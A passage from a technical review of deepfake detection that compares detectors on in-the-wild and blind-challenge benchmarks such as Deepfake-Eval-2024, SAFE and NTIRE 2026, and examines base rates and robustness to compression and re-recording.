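All the tests so far use images whose generator the researchers know. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people flagged as possibly synthetic during 2024, mostly on social media and on TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection site for journalists and fact-checkers. It includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The people who posted these files rarely named the tool they used, so some may come from private fine-tunes or other privately built generators.

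The researchers ran nine free detectors on the collection and compared the scores with those on the datasets the detectors' developers had used. The mean AUC of the three video detectors fell from 0.93 to 0.55. It fell from almost 1.00 to 0.51 for the three audio detectors and from 0.97 to 0.54 for the three image detectors. One of the image detectors, Ojha, flagged 99.9% of the fakes, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

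Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors and reported the best one for each medium without naming it. The best image detector was 82% accurate. When it flagged an image it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The best video detector was 78% accurate and the best audio detector 89%. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the seven analysts who labelled the data could not trace a clip to its source, they marked it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

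The labelling may also have removed the most convincing fakes. The analysts looked for original sources, relied on published fact-checks and searched for visible or audible mistakes, and they excluded any file they could not classify as real or fake. A skilled forger with a private generator would try to produce files that are just as hard to classify.

Many of the failures occurred because the videos differed from the detectors' training data. The researchers used watermarks and visual clues to sort the videos by how they had apparently been made. Two detectors trained mainly on face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another's body, were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models such as Sora. After the researchers trained them further on 60% of the collection, the difference fell to 5.4%. Even then, videos remained difficult if only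 some of the faces were fake, or if someone had altered an object or location but not the faces.

Further training on the images helped much less at first, with the best free detector reaching only 69%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, trained on the same data split and reached 81%, close to the best commercial detector. They used the simple design of Ojha and colleagues, but adjusted all the network's weights instead of freezing them and chose the training settings more carefully. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With a rate of 0.001, a CLIP-trained network was right on 61% of the validation images, the same score as always answering "fake". With a rate of 0.00001, it was right on 84%. The larger steps had presumably destroyed what the network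 had learned before.

This does not mean that a free detector matches the commercial ones on unseen generators. Castaneda and colleagues trained on 1,161 images from the collection and tested on 789 others, so the training and test sets probably both included images from the same tools, and perhaps the same people. The commercial detector had no such advantage, since its developers never saw the data. The result is more useful for showing how little data a detector needs to adapt, because about a thousand labelled images were enough even though nobody knew which generators had made them.

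### What detection companies add

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares more kinds of detector on the same 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. It tests five commercial services, 24 free detectors and seven general-purpose AI models that can read images. The fakes include stills from closed video generators such as Sora and Veo, face swaps, pictures edited with a phone's AI tools, and images from unidentified tools. The table shows selected results.

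| Detector | Type | Fakes caught (of 79) | Real images flagged (of 21) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | commercial | 77* | 3 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 66 | 2 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | commercial | 28 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Hive | commercial | 24 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | commercial | 20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | general-purpose model | 41 | 1 | 0.70 |
| DRCT | free | 28 | 2 | 0.87 |
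| Community Forensics | free | 42 | 8 | 0.62 |

*Neural Defend gave no verdict on one fake.

Three of the five commercial services missed about two-thirds or more of the fakes. TruthScan and Hive still usually scored fakes higher than real images, with AUCs of 0.90 or more, so their developers had apparently set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. Customers who get the score as well as the verdict could choose a lower threshold.

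Community Forensics, the best detector in the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, did only slightly better than chance here. It caught 42 of 79 fakes but flagged 8 of 21 real pictures. Most of the images differ from those Park and Owens designed it for. Their dataset contains entirely synthetic pictures, whereas many of these fakes are real photographs with a new face or a small edit. Also, 78 of the 100 images are at most 256 pixels on their longer side, which leaves little of the fine detail that such detectors use.

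The set is too small to rank the companies. Misclassifying one real image changes the false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points, and Deshmukh and colleagues ran each detector once and calculated no confidence intervals. The first two services did well enough on difficult material that the difference between them and the rest is probably real. Their developers may have trained on newer images or set better thresholds, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to tell whether they did.

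### Closed, new or different in kind

These failures could occur because a generator is closed, because it appeared after the detector's developers had collected their training images, or because it makes fakes by a different process and so may leave different traces. Most of the hard cases combine at least two of these properties. Midjourney v7, for example, is closed and newer than most of the detectors that Ren and colleagues tested.

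*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on videos made only with open generators, so secrecy can't explain the drop in performance it found. The generators made 20,445 videos of people, using captions of 1,363 real videos as prompts so that the real and synthetic videos would show similar scenes. Twelve detectors trained on face swaps and similar manipulations had a mean AUC of 0.99 on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of such manipulations, and 0.72 on the new videos. One of them, FTCN, fell from 0.997 to 0.45.

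The videos are newer than face swaps and also made differently, and either difference could explain that drop. Leotta and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. They trained nine detector designs from scratch on videos from four generators (CogVideoX, Wan2.1, LTX-2.3 and MAGI-1), then tested them on new videos from the same four, videos from four other generators that use more recent techniques, and three older collections of manipulated faces. The table gives the AUCs.

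| Detector design | Generators used in training | Held-out generators | Older face manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltFreezing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Effort | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| RECCE | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| UCF | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| DFD-FCG | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GenConViT | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| ProDet | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| GenD | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

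Seven of the nine designs learned the task well. Their mean AUC was 0.97 on familiar generators and 0.94 on the held-out ones, but only 0.64 on face manipulations from around 2019. The detectors were trained on recent generators that synthesise whole videos, while the older fakes alter a face in a real video. This difference, rather than the fakes' age, can explain the drop.

The held-out result probably overstates how well detectors would catch privately built generators. The eight generators have much in common, and the developers of Self-Forcing, one of the held-out four, started from a small version of Wan2.1. The test videos also came straight from the generators, without the compression that social media platforms apply. But the experiment shows that a detector can catch a generator it wasn't trained on when that generator works much like the ones it was trained on.

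Whether a generator counts as a different kind depends on the detector. Three detectors designed for fully synthetic video also did badly on *SynthForensics*, with AUCs of 0.49, 0.59 and 0.49, although one of them, MM-Det, had been trained on an earlier collection of diffusion videos. Similarly, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion's decoder often miss FLUX images, although FLUX is also a latent diffusion model.

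There is less evidence that secrecy matters by itself. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the original Community Forensics detector caught 94.5% of images from OpenAI's GPT-4o but 66.0% of those from Google's Nano Banana, both closed generators. Rajan and colleagues' autoencoding detector also caught nearly all the Midjourney images it was tested on. The GPT-4o and Midjourney results suggest that secret weights alone are not enough to defeat a detector.

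Secrecy can still make detection harder indirectly. Nobody outside the company can run photographs through a secret decoder to make training fakes, and a company can change its model without announcing it. Content rules also limit the pictures that researchers can request. Leotta and colleagues left out closed generators partly because of those rules and partly because many stamp visible watermarks on their videos, which a detector could learn instead of subtler traces.

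Content rules matter because detectors can also fail on unfamiliar subjects, as SAFE and AIDE did in the tests described earlier. In *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on fakes from two versions of Stable Diffusion to test how they handle unfamiliar subjects and generators together. One detector, SSP, scored 93% on GenImage, 78% on ImagiNet and 60% on the internet pictures in Chameleon. Their own detector, FusionDetect, which combines features from CLIP and DINOv2, had more even scores of 83%, 83% and 76%.

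This is a weaker test of unfamiliar subjects than it appears, because none of the three subject mixes was wholly new to the detectors. The training set included pictures derived from GenImage and ImagiNet, and fakes generated from prompts based on Chameleon. Amanzadi and colleagues also built OmniGen, a test set from 12 generators that includes closed models, recent open ones and community fine-tunes, and report a 4.48% gain in accuracy for FusionDetect on it. The fine-tunes are useful because they are the nearest public equivalent of a forger's privately adapted model.

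Testing one detector on open and closed generators of the same age, with the same prompts, file format and false-alarm rate, would better isolate the effect of secrecy. The data for a first attempt already exist. Park and Owens prompted all their commercial models with captions from the same source, including the open FLUX.1 and the closed Imagen 3 and Ideogram, which are about the same age. For their SynthCLIC dataset, Willi and colleagues used descriptions of the same photographs to generate images with Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Neither group set out to compare open with closed generators, but anyone could score the open and closed models' images separately.

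Newness and secrecy are harder to separate for a privately built generator, because it stays new to detector makers until they have labelled examples. They can buy examples from a commercial service on the day it launches, but for a private generator they have to wait until investigators prove by other means that particular files are fake, as the TrueMedia analysts did when they traced a video back to its original. Forgers could delay this proof for a long time by using their generator sparingly, or only on subjects with no original to trace.

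## What happened when detectors were tested blind?

Researchers who test their own detector know what is in the test, and they can keep adjusting the detector until its scores look good. In a blind challenge, organisers collect the test files, keep them secret and run detectors submitted by outside teams on them. This is closer to running a detector on fakes from a privately built generator, but it is still imperfect because organisers can only use fakes they make, buy or find online.

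### Face swaps from the internet

Facebook, now Meta, ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge from December 2019 to March 2020, offering a million dollars in prizes for spotting face swaps. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe how they filmed 3,426 paid actors and released about 119,000 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake. They withheld two test sets. A public leaderboard showed entrants' scores on the first set of 4,000 clips during the contest, and the second set of 10,000 clips decided the winners.

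The best accuracy among 2,114 entrants was 82.56% on the public test set and 65.18% on the hidden one, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Half the clips in each set were fake, so guessing would score 50%.

The two figures come from different models. The winner on the hidden set had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. None of the top three on the public leaderboard finished in the final top five. Some of the leaders had probably tuned their models to the leaderboard, although Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that scored well on one test generally scored well on the other.

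The hidden set was harder mainly because half of its clips came from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues scored entrants by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers and is 0.69 for a detector that always answers "50% likely to be fake". The winner's log loss was 0.20 on clips that Facebook had made and 0.66 on clips from the internet. This means it gave the correct answer a typical probability of about 82% on Facebook's clips and 52% on the internet clips.

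New generator weights can't explain that difference. Facebook made most of its fakes with an autoencoder with one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of two people. To swap their faces, the software encodes a frame of one person and decodes it with the other's decoder. Each pair of people needs its own model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. The people in the hidden test did not appear in the training clips, so their swaps came from models whose output no entrant had seen. The winner still did well on them.

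The internet fakes probably came from privately trained models too. Dolhansky and colleagues say people usually make public deepfakes with off-the-shelf software such as DeepFaceLab, which works in much the same way. Entrants therefore faced fakes of a familiar design, made by strangers using their own footage, settings and editing. The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734. Some of the difficulty came from the real clips, because the organisers deliberately included makeup tutorials and other footage likely to confuse a detector.

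### Video detectors that never saw the data

The 2025 SAFE video challenge gave entrants no data, not even for training. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that 12 teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days. Teams uploaded their detectors to Hugging Face, and the organisers ran them on identical hardware with no internet connection, so a detector could not send out the test videos or consult an online service. An earlier SAFE competition, described in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025), covered synthetic speech.

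The first of the two tasks used unprocessed video, and the second used processed copies. For the first task, the organisers collected 1,064 real clips from 21 kinds of source, including drone footage, lectures, sports, selfies and wildlife cameras. They removed the sound and cut each clip to between five and ten seconds.

The fakes came from 13 generators, with about 100 videos from each. Ten turn a still image and a text description into a video. The organisers sampled 100 real clips and had a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, pick a clear frame from each and describe the clip. All ten generators worked from these same 100 frames and descriptions, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising subjects that appeared only in the fakes. The other three were a model that animates people to match recorded speech, a generator of dashcam footage and a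 simulator of indoor workplaces.

Teams could submit up to three times a day and got leaderboard feedback on six unnamed generators. The organisers withheld the other seven until the end. Final scores covered all 13, so they partly reflect performance on generators for which teams had already received feedback.

The best team, GRIP-UNINA from the University of Naples, scored an AUC of 0.93 on the whole set. An older detector that the organisers entered for comparison got 0.74. The table shows the AUC for the five leading teams, averaged over the generators in each group.

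| Team | Generators used in training | Six with feedback | Seven withheld | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | four open models | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ISPL-Realynx | more than 45 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DASH | one open model | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LEmma1727 | one open model | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Truebees | not published | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

These teams had a mean AUC of 0.94 on the generators with feedback and 0.84 on the withheld ones, which means that on average their detectors ranked 6% of fake-real pairs in the wrong order in the first group and 16% in the second. Trapeznikov and colleagues nevertheless write that there was no large gap between the two parts of the test.

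The real footage does not seem to be responsible, because mean AUC was 0.89 both for the real sources with feedback and for the withheld ones. Feedback may have helped teams on the first six generators, but the two groups of generators differed in other ways. All three unusual generators were in the withheld group, and two of them, the speech-driven model and the workplace simulator, were among the hardest to detect. Trapeznikov and colleagues also point out that Seedance 1 Pro, which was also hard to detect, was newer. However, the leading teams averaged 0.98 on Runway Gen-4 Turbo, a closed generator on which they had no feedback.

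For a privately built generator, 0.84 is the more relevant figure, since a forger doesn't run a leaderboard.

### Does it matter whether the generator is open?

SAFE's results allow a rough comparison of open and closed generators, though the organisers did not make one. Their paper marks Veo 2 as open source, but Google offers it only as a hosted service, so it counts as closed here. The table averages the printed score for each generator.

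| | Closed generators | Open generators |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.96 (Veo 2, PixVerse 4.5, Kling 2.0) | 0.92 (Wan 2.1, Hunyuan, FramePack) |
| Withheld | 0.86 (Vidu 2.0, Video-01, Seedance 1 Pro, Runway Gen-4 Turbo) | 0.82 (Hunyuan-Avatar, Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, PhysicalAI) |
| All | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Closed generators were, if anything, slightly easier to detect, but the difference is too small to rely on. For most of the withheld generators, the printed average does not match the scores of the five teams listed beside it. Averaging those five scores instead gives 0.89 for closed generators and 0.88 for open ones. The open group also contains all three of the unusual generators. Still, if secret weights were a serious obstacle in themselves, detectors should have scored clearly lower on the closed generators, and they did not.

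Two teams trained their detectors on open generators and still scored highly on private ones. GRIP-UNINA trained on fakes from Pyramid Flow, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and Allegro, all older than most of the generators in the test. The test included none of the four, but the team's AUC was 1.00 on Veo 2 and 0.99 on Kling 2.0. DASH, from Sungkyunkwan University, used one open model, Wan 2.2, and scored 0.99 on both Veo 2 and Runway Gen-4 Turbo.

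Both teams also trained on real videos that they had passed through an autoencoder. GRIP-UNINA added a step, described in *Seeing What Matters*, to make the detector rely on the diagonal traces that survive compression. The researchers used a wavelet transform to split each frame into 16 bands by scale and direction. They then made extra copies of each fake, replacing some bands with those of the matching real video but never the bands with the finer diagonal detail. Only those bands still differed from the original in every fake, so the detector had to learn from them. In the paper's own tests, a detector trained on a single generator, Pyramid Flow, gained about 12% in accuracy over earlier detectors, averaged across 15 generators.

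Results on the withheld generators suggest that training on a wide range of generators matters more than Trapeznikov and colleagues imply. They conclude from DASH's result that a detector's design and training method matter just as much. ISPL-Realynx, from the Politecnico di Milano, trained on more than 45 generators and lost only two points between the two groups. DASH and LEmma1727, which both relied on Wan 2.2 and used very similar methods, lost 14 and 16. Both scored 0.62 on Video-01, MiniMax's closed model, where ISPL-Realynx scored 0.96. Comparing five teams with different designs is not a controlled experiment, but someone worried about an unknown generator would prefer ISPL-Realynx, which scored more evenly, to DASH, which scored higher on familiar types.

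Despite its wide training, ISPL-Realynx did no better than chance at telling unfamiliar real dashcam footage from fakes (AUC 0.49). The dashcam clips were unusual in having only ten frames a second and an older compression format, MPEG-4. DASH reached an AUC of 0.95 on the same clips, perhaps because its training videos or its way of combining frames suited them better.

### Images from generators kept out of training

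NTIRE 2026, a challenge at a computer-vision workshop in June 2026, tested detectors of still images. It was less strict than SAFE because entrants received a large training set. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*) gave entrants 100,000 photographs from the web and about 177,000 fakes from 20 open generators, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1 Kontext. They kept all the closed generators and most of the best open ones for validation and testing.

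The organisers wrote the prompts from descriptions of the photographs. They also matched the fakes to the photographs in size, shape and JPEG quality, which removes several of the accidental clues that have inflated scores on older collections.

Entrants saw their scores on a public test before facing a hidden one. Each test had 2,500 images, about half of them fake. The hidden fakes came from ten generators, five open and five closed. The closed ones were Google's Nano Banana 2 and Imagen 4 Ultra, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, ByteDance's Seedream 5 Lite and xAI's Grok Imagine. Half of the ten generators had already appeared in the public test.

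The competition had two tracks, each using half of the images. In the first, the organisers left the images unchanged. In the second, they applied one to five random changes in a row, such as blur, noise, cropping or compression. The training set came with 12 kinds of change, and the hidden test used 24, including AI-based compression and attacks designed to erase watermarks. The final ranking depended on the second track. In total, 511 people registered and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The table gives the AUC of the top nine teams, averaged over the public and hidden tests, and the data each team described adding to the official training set.

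| Team | Added training data | Unprocessed images | Processed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | public datasets, open generators and closed services | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | public datasets and open generators | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | two public datasets | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| INTSIG | five public datasets | 0.990 | 0.913 |
| vincentlc | none described | 0.953 | 0.873 |
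| UESTC | fakes from diffusion models and other methods | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| Reagvis Labs | none | 0.945 | 0.860 |
| PSU | none described | 0.923 | 0.841 |
| Shallow Real | Community Forensics | 0.995 | 0.834 |

INTSIG's average for unprocessed images does not match the two scores the organisers calculated it from, probably because the public score, which they give as 0.981, is a misprint. *HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the team's own paper, reports 0.990 on that test, which would make the printed average correct.

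Unlike in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, scores did not fall sharply on the hidden test. In the processed track, seven of the nine teams scored higher on the hidden test than on the public one, and the other two lost about 0.003 or less. This must be partly because the two tests shared generators. The real photographs were also more like the training photographs than they would be in practice, because the organisers took both from the same filtered web collection. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge and SAFE, entrants had to handle real footage from sources they had not seen.

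### Did samples from closed generators help?

The winning team, MICV from the Chinese company Ant Group, bought images from closed services, including Seedream, Kling, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, and added them to a training set of millions of images. Nano Banana Pro was also in the public test, and some of the others were earlier or related versions of models in the hidden test. The team then averaged the outputs of two detectors built from six copies of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network.

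The runner-up, Ant International, trained on about a million images and scored almost the same as the winner, MICV. It generated fakes with four open models and added two public collections. It names no closed service, although the public collections may contain some closed-model images. On the hidden test, its AUC was slightly higher than MICV's in both tracks, at 0.9971 against 0.9969 on unprocessed images and 0.9711 against 0.9707 on processed ones. Images from closed services therefore gave MICV no measurable advantage, at least over a rival with a very large detector, which has 14 billion parameters and handles only about two images a second.

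Reagvis Labs' result better shows what a detector can learn from open generators alone, because its researchers state that they trained only on the official data. Their AUC on unprocessed images in the hidden test was 0.948. The organisers do not publish scores for single generators, but if all ten supplied equal numbers of images, the AUC on the closed five must have been at least 0.896, since the AUC on the open five cannot exceed 1.0. A detector trained only on open generators can therefore do well at ranking images from very recent closed ones as more likely to be fake than real photographs, provided the images are unaltered and the photographs are of a familiar kind.

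Shallow Real did even better by also training on Community Forensics, Park and Owens's collection of images from thousands of mostly downloadable models. It used a single DINOv3 network rather than several combined, and its AUC on unprocessed images was 0.995. By the same reasoning, its AUC on the closed generators in the hidden test was at least 0.99.

All six teams that described adding data scored 0.973 or higher on unprocessed images, and the three that did not scored 0.953 or lower. But the four teams with scores of at least 0.99 all used DINOv3, and none of those three did, so we can't tell from the contest how much of the gain came from the added images and how much from the network. INTSIG's own experiments suggest that adding data has limits. Wu and colleagues report that one of its DINOv3 detectors, trained on the official data and two public datasets, had an AUC of 0.986 on unprocessed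 images in the public test, and 0.981 after further training with three more datasets.

Extra training images did little to prepare a detector for processed images. Shallow Real came third on unprocessed images, ahead of INTSIG and TeleAI-TeleGuard, but last of the nine detectors on processed ones, where its AUC fell to 0.834. MICV and Ant International both trained on images they had damaged with varying severity, and their AUCs fell by only about 0.025.

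TeleAI-TeleGuard's researchers looked through the validation images, noticed kinds of damage that the official training tools did not imitate, and added speckle noise, colour casts and moiré patterns to their training. This was sensible, but it made the test only partly blind. Nobody can study sample images from a privately built generator in the same way, although a defender could still study how files typically get damaged on a particular platform.

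NTIRE ranked detectors by AUC alone, which doesn't test whether a detector's threshold is well chosen. Wu and colleagues calculated an F1 score for their detector as well. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and it is low if either is low. On the public test, F1 was 0.94 for unprocessed images (AUC 0.99) and 0.81 for processed ones (AUC 0.91). They also tested the detector on other collections of images that had circulated on social media. Balanced accuracy was 97.9% for DALL·E 3, 97.7% for Midjourney and 91.8% for Firefly. The Midjourney result is weaker evidence because GenImage, one of the team's training datasets, contains Midjourney images. On BFree-Online, which includes many real photographs partly repainted with AI, balanced accuracy was 82.1%.

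### When almost every video is real

About half the files in these challenges were fake, but fakes are much rarer on most platforms. SAFE's best team shows how much this matters. At the threshold it chose, GRIP-UNINA caught 84% of fakes and flagged 12% of real videos. Suppose a platform ran this detector on a million videos, of which 1% were fake:

1. There are 10,000 fakes, and the detector flags 84% of them, or 8,400.
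2. There are 990,000 real videos, and the detector flags 12% of them, or 118,800.
3. The detector flags 127,200 videos in total, of which 8,400 are fake. That is 6.6%, or about one in fifteen.

Reviewers would need 2,120 hours to spend a minute on each flagged video. The detector would still be somewhat useful, because fakes would be more than six times as common among the flagged videos as in the whole million. At a fact-checking desk where half of the incoming videos are fake, about 88% of the videos the same detector flagged would be fake.

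Dolhansky and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that makes this correction directly:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α · FP)

TP is the number of fakes flagged in a test, FP is the number of real videos flagged, and α is the number of real videos per fake in practice divided by the number per fake in the test. If the test has equal numbers of each and the platform has 99 real videos per fake, α is 99. With 84 of every 100 fakes and 12 of every 100 real videos flagged, the formula gives 84 / (84 + 99 · 12), which is 6.6% again.

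A better threshold would help only up to a point. For half of its flags on this platform to be correct, the detector would have to keep catching 84% of fakes while flagging about 0.85% of real videos, one-fourteenth of its actual false-alarm rate. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that none of the detectors in SAFE could operate at false-alarm rates below 1%.

The 84% figure is also generous for a privately built generator, because it includes the six generators on which teams had feedback. Fakes may be far rarer than 1% of videos. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in realistic conditions. At one in a million, GRIP-UNINA's detector would flag about 120,000 real videos for each fake it checked, and it would miss about one fake in six.

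## Does detection survive compression, editing and re-recording?

Files usually change before they reach a detector, such as when a messaging app shrinks a picture, a platform compresses it, or someone posts a screenshot of it. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) measured what three platforms do to images. Facebook shrank anything wider than 720 pixels and saved it as a JPEG with a quality setting between 61 and 92 out of 100. X allowed a width of 1,200 pixels and used a quality of 87. Telegram allowed a height of 800 pixels and used a quality of 85.

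### What processing removes

JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It saves space by dividing the strength of each pattern by a fixed number and rounding the result. The divisors are larger for fine patterns, because people rarely notice when those disappear. In the example table from the JPEG standard, which many programs use at quality 50, the divisor is 16 for the even tone and 99 for the finest pattern. If both have a strength of 48, the even tone becomes 3, and multiplying by 16 restores it, but the finest pattern becomes 0.48, which rounds to zero and can't be restored.

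Many generator traces are faint and fine, so they are among the first details that processing removes. The upsampling ripple in the earlier example alternated between 10 and 9.6. Halving the picture's size by averaging neighbouring pixels gives 9.8 everywhere, which removes the ripple. Blur has a similar effect. Noise hides the trace under random variation like that produced by real cameras.

X does not alter pictures of 768 × 768 pixels or less, which provides a natural experiment. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested NPR, a detector that relies on differences between neighbouring pixels. It caught 43% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are 512 pixels wide, both before and after they were shared on X, but 8% after they were shared on Facebook. SDXL's images are 1,024 pixels wide, so X compresses them without shrinking them. NPR, which was trained on SDXL images, caught all of them before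 sharing, 62% after X and 21% after Facebook.

Li, Yan and colleagues compressed their test images at quality 50 and ran 11 detectors on them. Eight of the 11 labeled nearly every compressed image real, catching fewer than 2% of the fakes and passing at least 98% of the photographs. One of the eight, SAFE (unrelated to the SAFE challenges), caught 63% of the uncompressed fakes but none of the compressed ones. Its average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, about the level of guessing, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem.

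Some of this loss may come from the JPEG shortcut described earlier, in which a detector treats compression as a sign of a real photograph, rather than from compression removing the generator's traces. The same doubt applies to *TextRich* (2026), a test on images from OpenAI's closed GPT-Image-2, because its fakes were all stored without loss while some of its real pictures were JPEGs. NPR did very well on the original files, but JPEG compression cut the share of fakes it caught to nearly zero in all six image categories.

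### Training on damaged copies

The usual remedy is to damage the training images at random, real and fake alike, so that the network has to rely on clues that survive. Wang and colleagues did this for their ProGAN detector. The damage also removes the link between compression and authenticity in the training data, since both classes now contain compressed files.

Results in *TrueFake* suggest that training on compressed images can help a detector keep working after images are shared online. The training data for one CLIP-based detector, CLIP-D, included some JPEG-compressed copies, while the data for another, P2G, did not. Both had trained on images from the generator StyleGAN2, and before sharing they caught 94% and 93% of its images. After the images were shared on Facebook, CLIP-D still caught 80% and P2G caught 2%. The detectors differ in other ways too, so the compressed copies may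 not explain the whole difference.

Training on damaged copies is not enough by itself. MISLNet was trained on compressed, blurred and resized images, yet it flagged 58% of real photographs as AI-generated after they had been through Facebook, up from 2% before. Unlike most of the other detectors, it had not started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs.

Entrants in the NTIRE image challenge used more elaborate training recipes. Gushchin and colleagues report that Ant International, the runner-up, prepared its training images at four levels, from undistorted to six successive distortions. One of the team's two networks trained only on distorted images, while the other also trained on undistorted ones.

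This kind of training can make a detector worse on clean files, because it teaches the network to rely less on fine traces even when they are present, as happened with the sharpening program SAN. Li, Yan and colleagues tried other alterations (rotation, colour changes and masking) with five detectors. No mixture raised any detector's accuracy on ordinary test files by as much as two percentage points. With colour changes, one detector, FreqNet, caught 37% of fakes instead of 66%, but correctly classified 90% of photographs instead of 66%. Very large networks can lose little accuracy on clean files, since Ant International's detector was still nearly perfect on untouched images.

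Recent detectors hold up much better under compression. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five of them on 20 sets of fully synthetic images, without retraining them for the test. Its own method had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% at JPEG quality 100 and 90.4% at quality 30. The next best, GAPL, fell from 91.3% to 74.7%. Cao and colleagues' larger detector, trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, stayed above 90% on images from several generators after strong blur, compression at quality 65, or halving of the image size. These tests apply one change at a time, but a picture forwarded several times goes through many.

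### Video

The second task of the SAFE video challenge tested detectors on processed clips. The organisers applied 14 changes to each of 78 fake and 84 real videos from the first task. The table shows the five leading teams' mean AUC, with the lowest and highest team scores, for the untouched clips and for 11 of the changes.

| Change | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.84–0.93 |
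| Different playback speed | 0.83 | 0.75–0.89 |
| Added captions | 0.83 | 0.75–0.89 |
| Black border | 0.82 | 0.76–0.88 |
| H.265 compression | 0.79 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Smaller frame | 0.79 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Colour correction | 0.78 | 0.69–0.85 |
| AV1 compression | 0.77 | 0.74–0.85 |
| H.264 compression | 0.77 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.74 | 0.67–0.79 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.63–0.83 |
| Filmed off a screen | 0.62 | 0.51–0.67 |

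With so few clips, differences of two or three points mean little. The six-point drop from adding a black border is still odd, because the border leaves the picture inside it unchanged. Saving an edited video normally compresses it again, which may account for much of the loss from captions and borders.

GRIP-UNINA, the winner on untouched video, built its training around traces that survive compression. Its AUC still varied with the type of compression, from 0.87 after H.265 and 0.85 after AV1 to 0.75 after H.264, the format nearly all the test videos were already in.

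The teams' detectors also got worse in different ways. Over the whole second task, GRIP-UNINA caught 66% of fakes, down from 84%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. ISPL-Realynx still caught 82%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 41%. On the imaginary platform with a million videos, 1% of them fake, GRIP-UNINA's rates for processed video would produce about 185,000 flags, of which 6,600, or one in 28, would be correct. For untouched video, one flag in 15 would be correct.

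Filming a screen with another camera hurt detection more than any other change, and it raised the false-alarm rate. Re-recorded real clips scored closer to the fakes, although Trapeznikov and colleagues had expected re-recording to make videos score as more authentic, because the new file comes from a camera. The screen's pixel grid may have added a regular pattern to the footage, somewhat like the pattern upsampling leaves, but the organisers did not test this. A newsroom that receives a phone recording of a television broadcast therefore can't put much weight on a detector's score, whether it points to real or fake.

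### Speech

The earlier SAFE competition took synthetic speech through three steps. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* describes a first task with 4,200 real recordings and 2,600 clips from 13 speech generators, a second with ordinary processing such as MP3 compression, and a third with laundering. As in the video challenge, entrants had no access to the data. ISPL, from the Politecnico di Milano, led on the raw clips and had these results:

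| Task | Fakes caught | Real recordings flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 79% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Processed | 67% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Laundered | 39% | 8% | 0.66 |

The organisers chose the laundering methods that most reduced the performance of their two baseline detectors, as a forger with access to public detectors might. Playing the speech aloud and re-recording it cut ISPL's balanced accuracy to 0.62, and combining this with echo and car noise cut it to 0.58.

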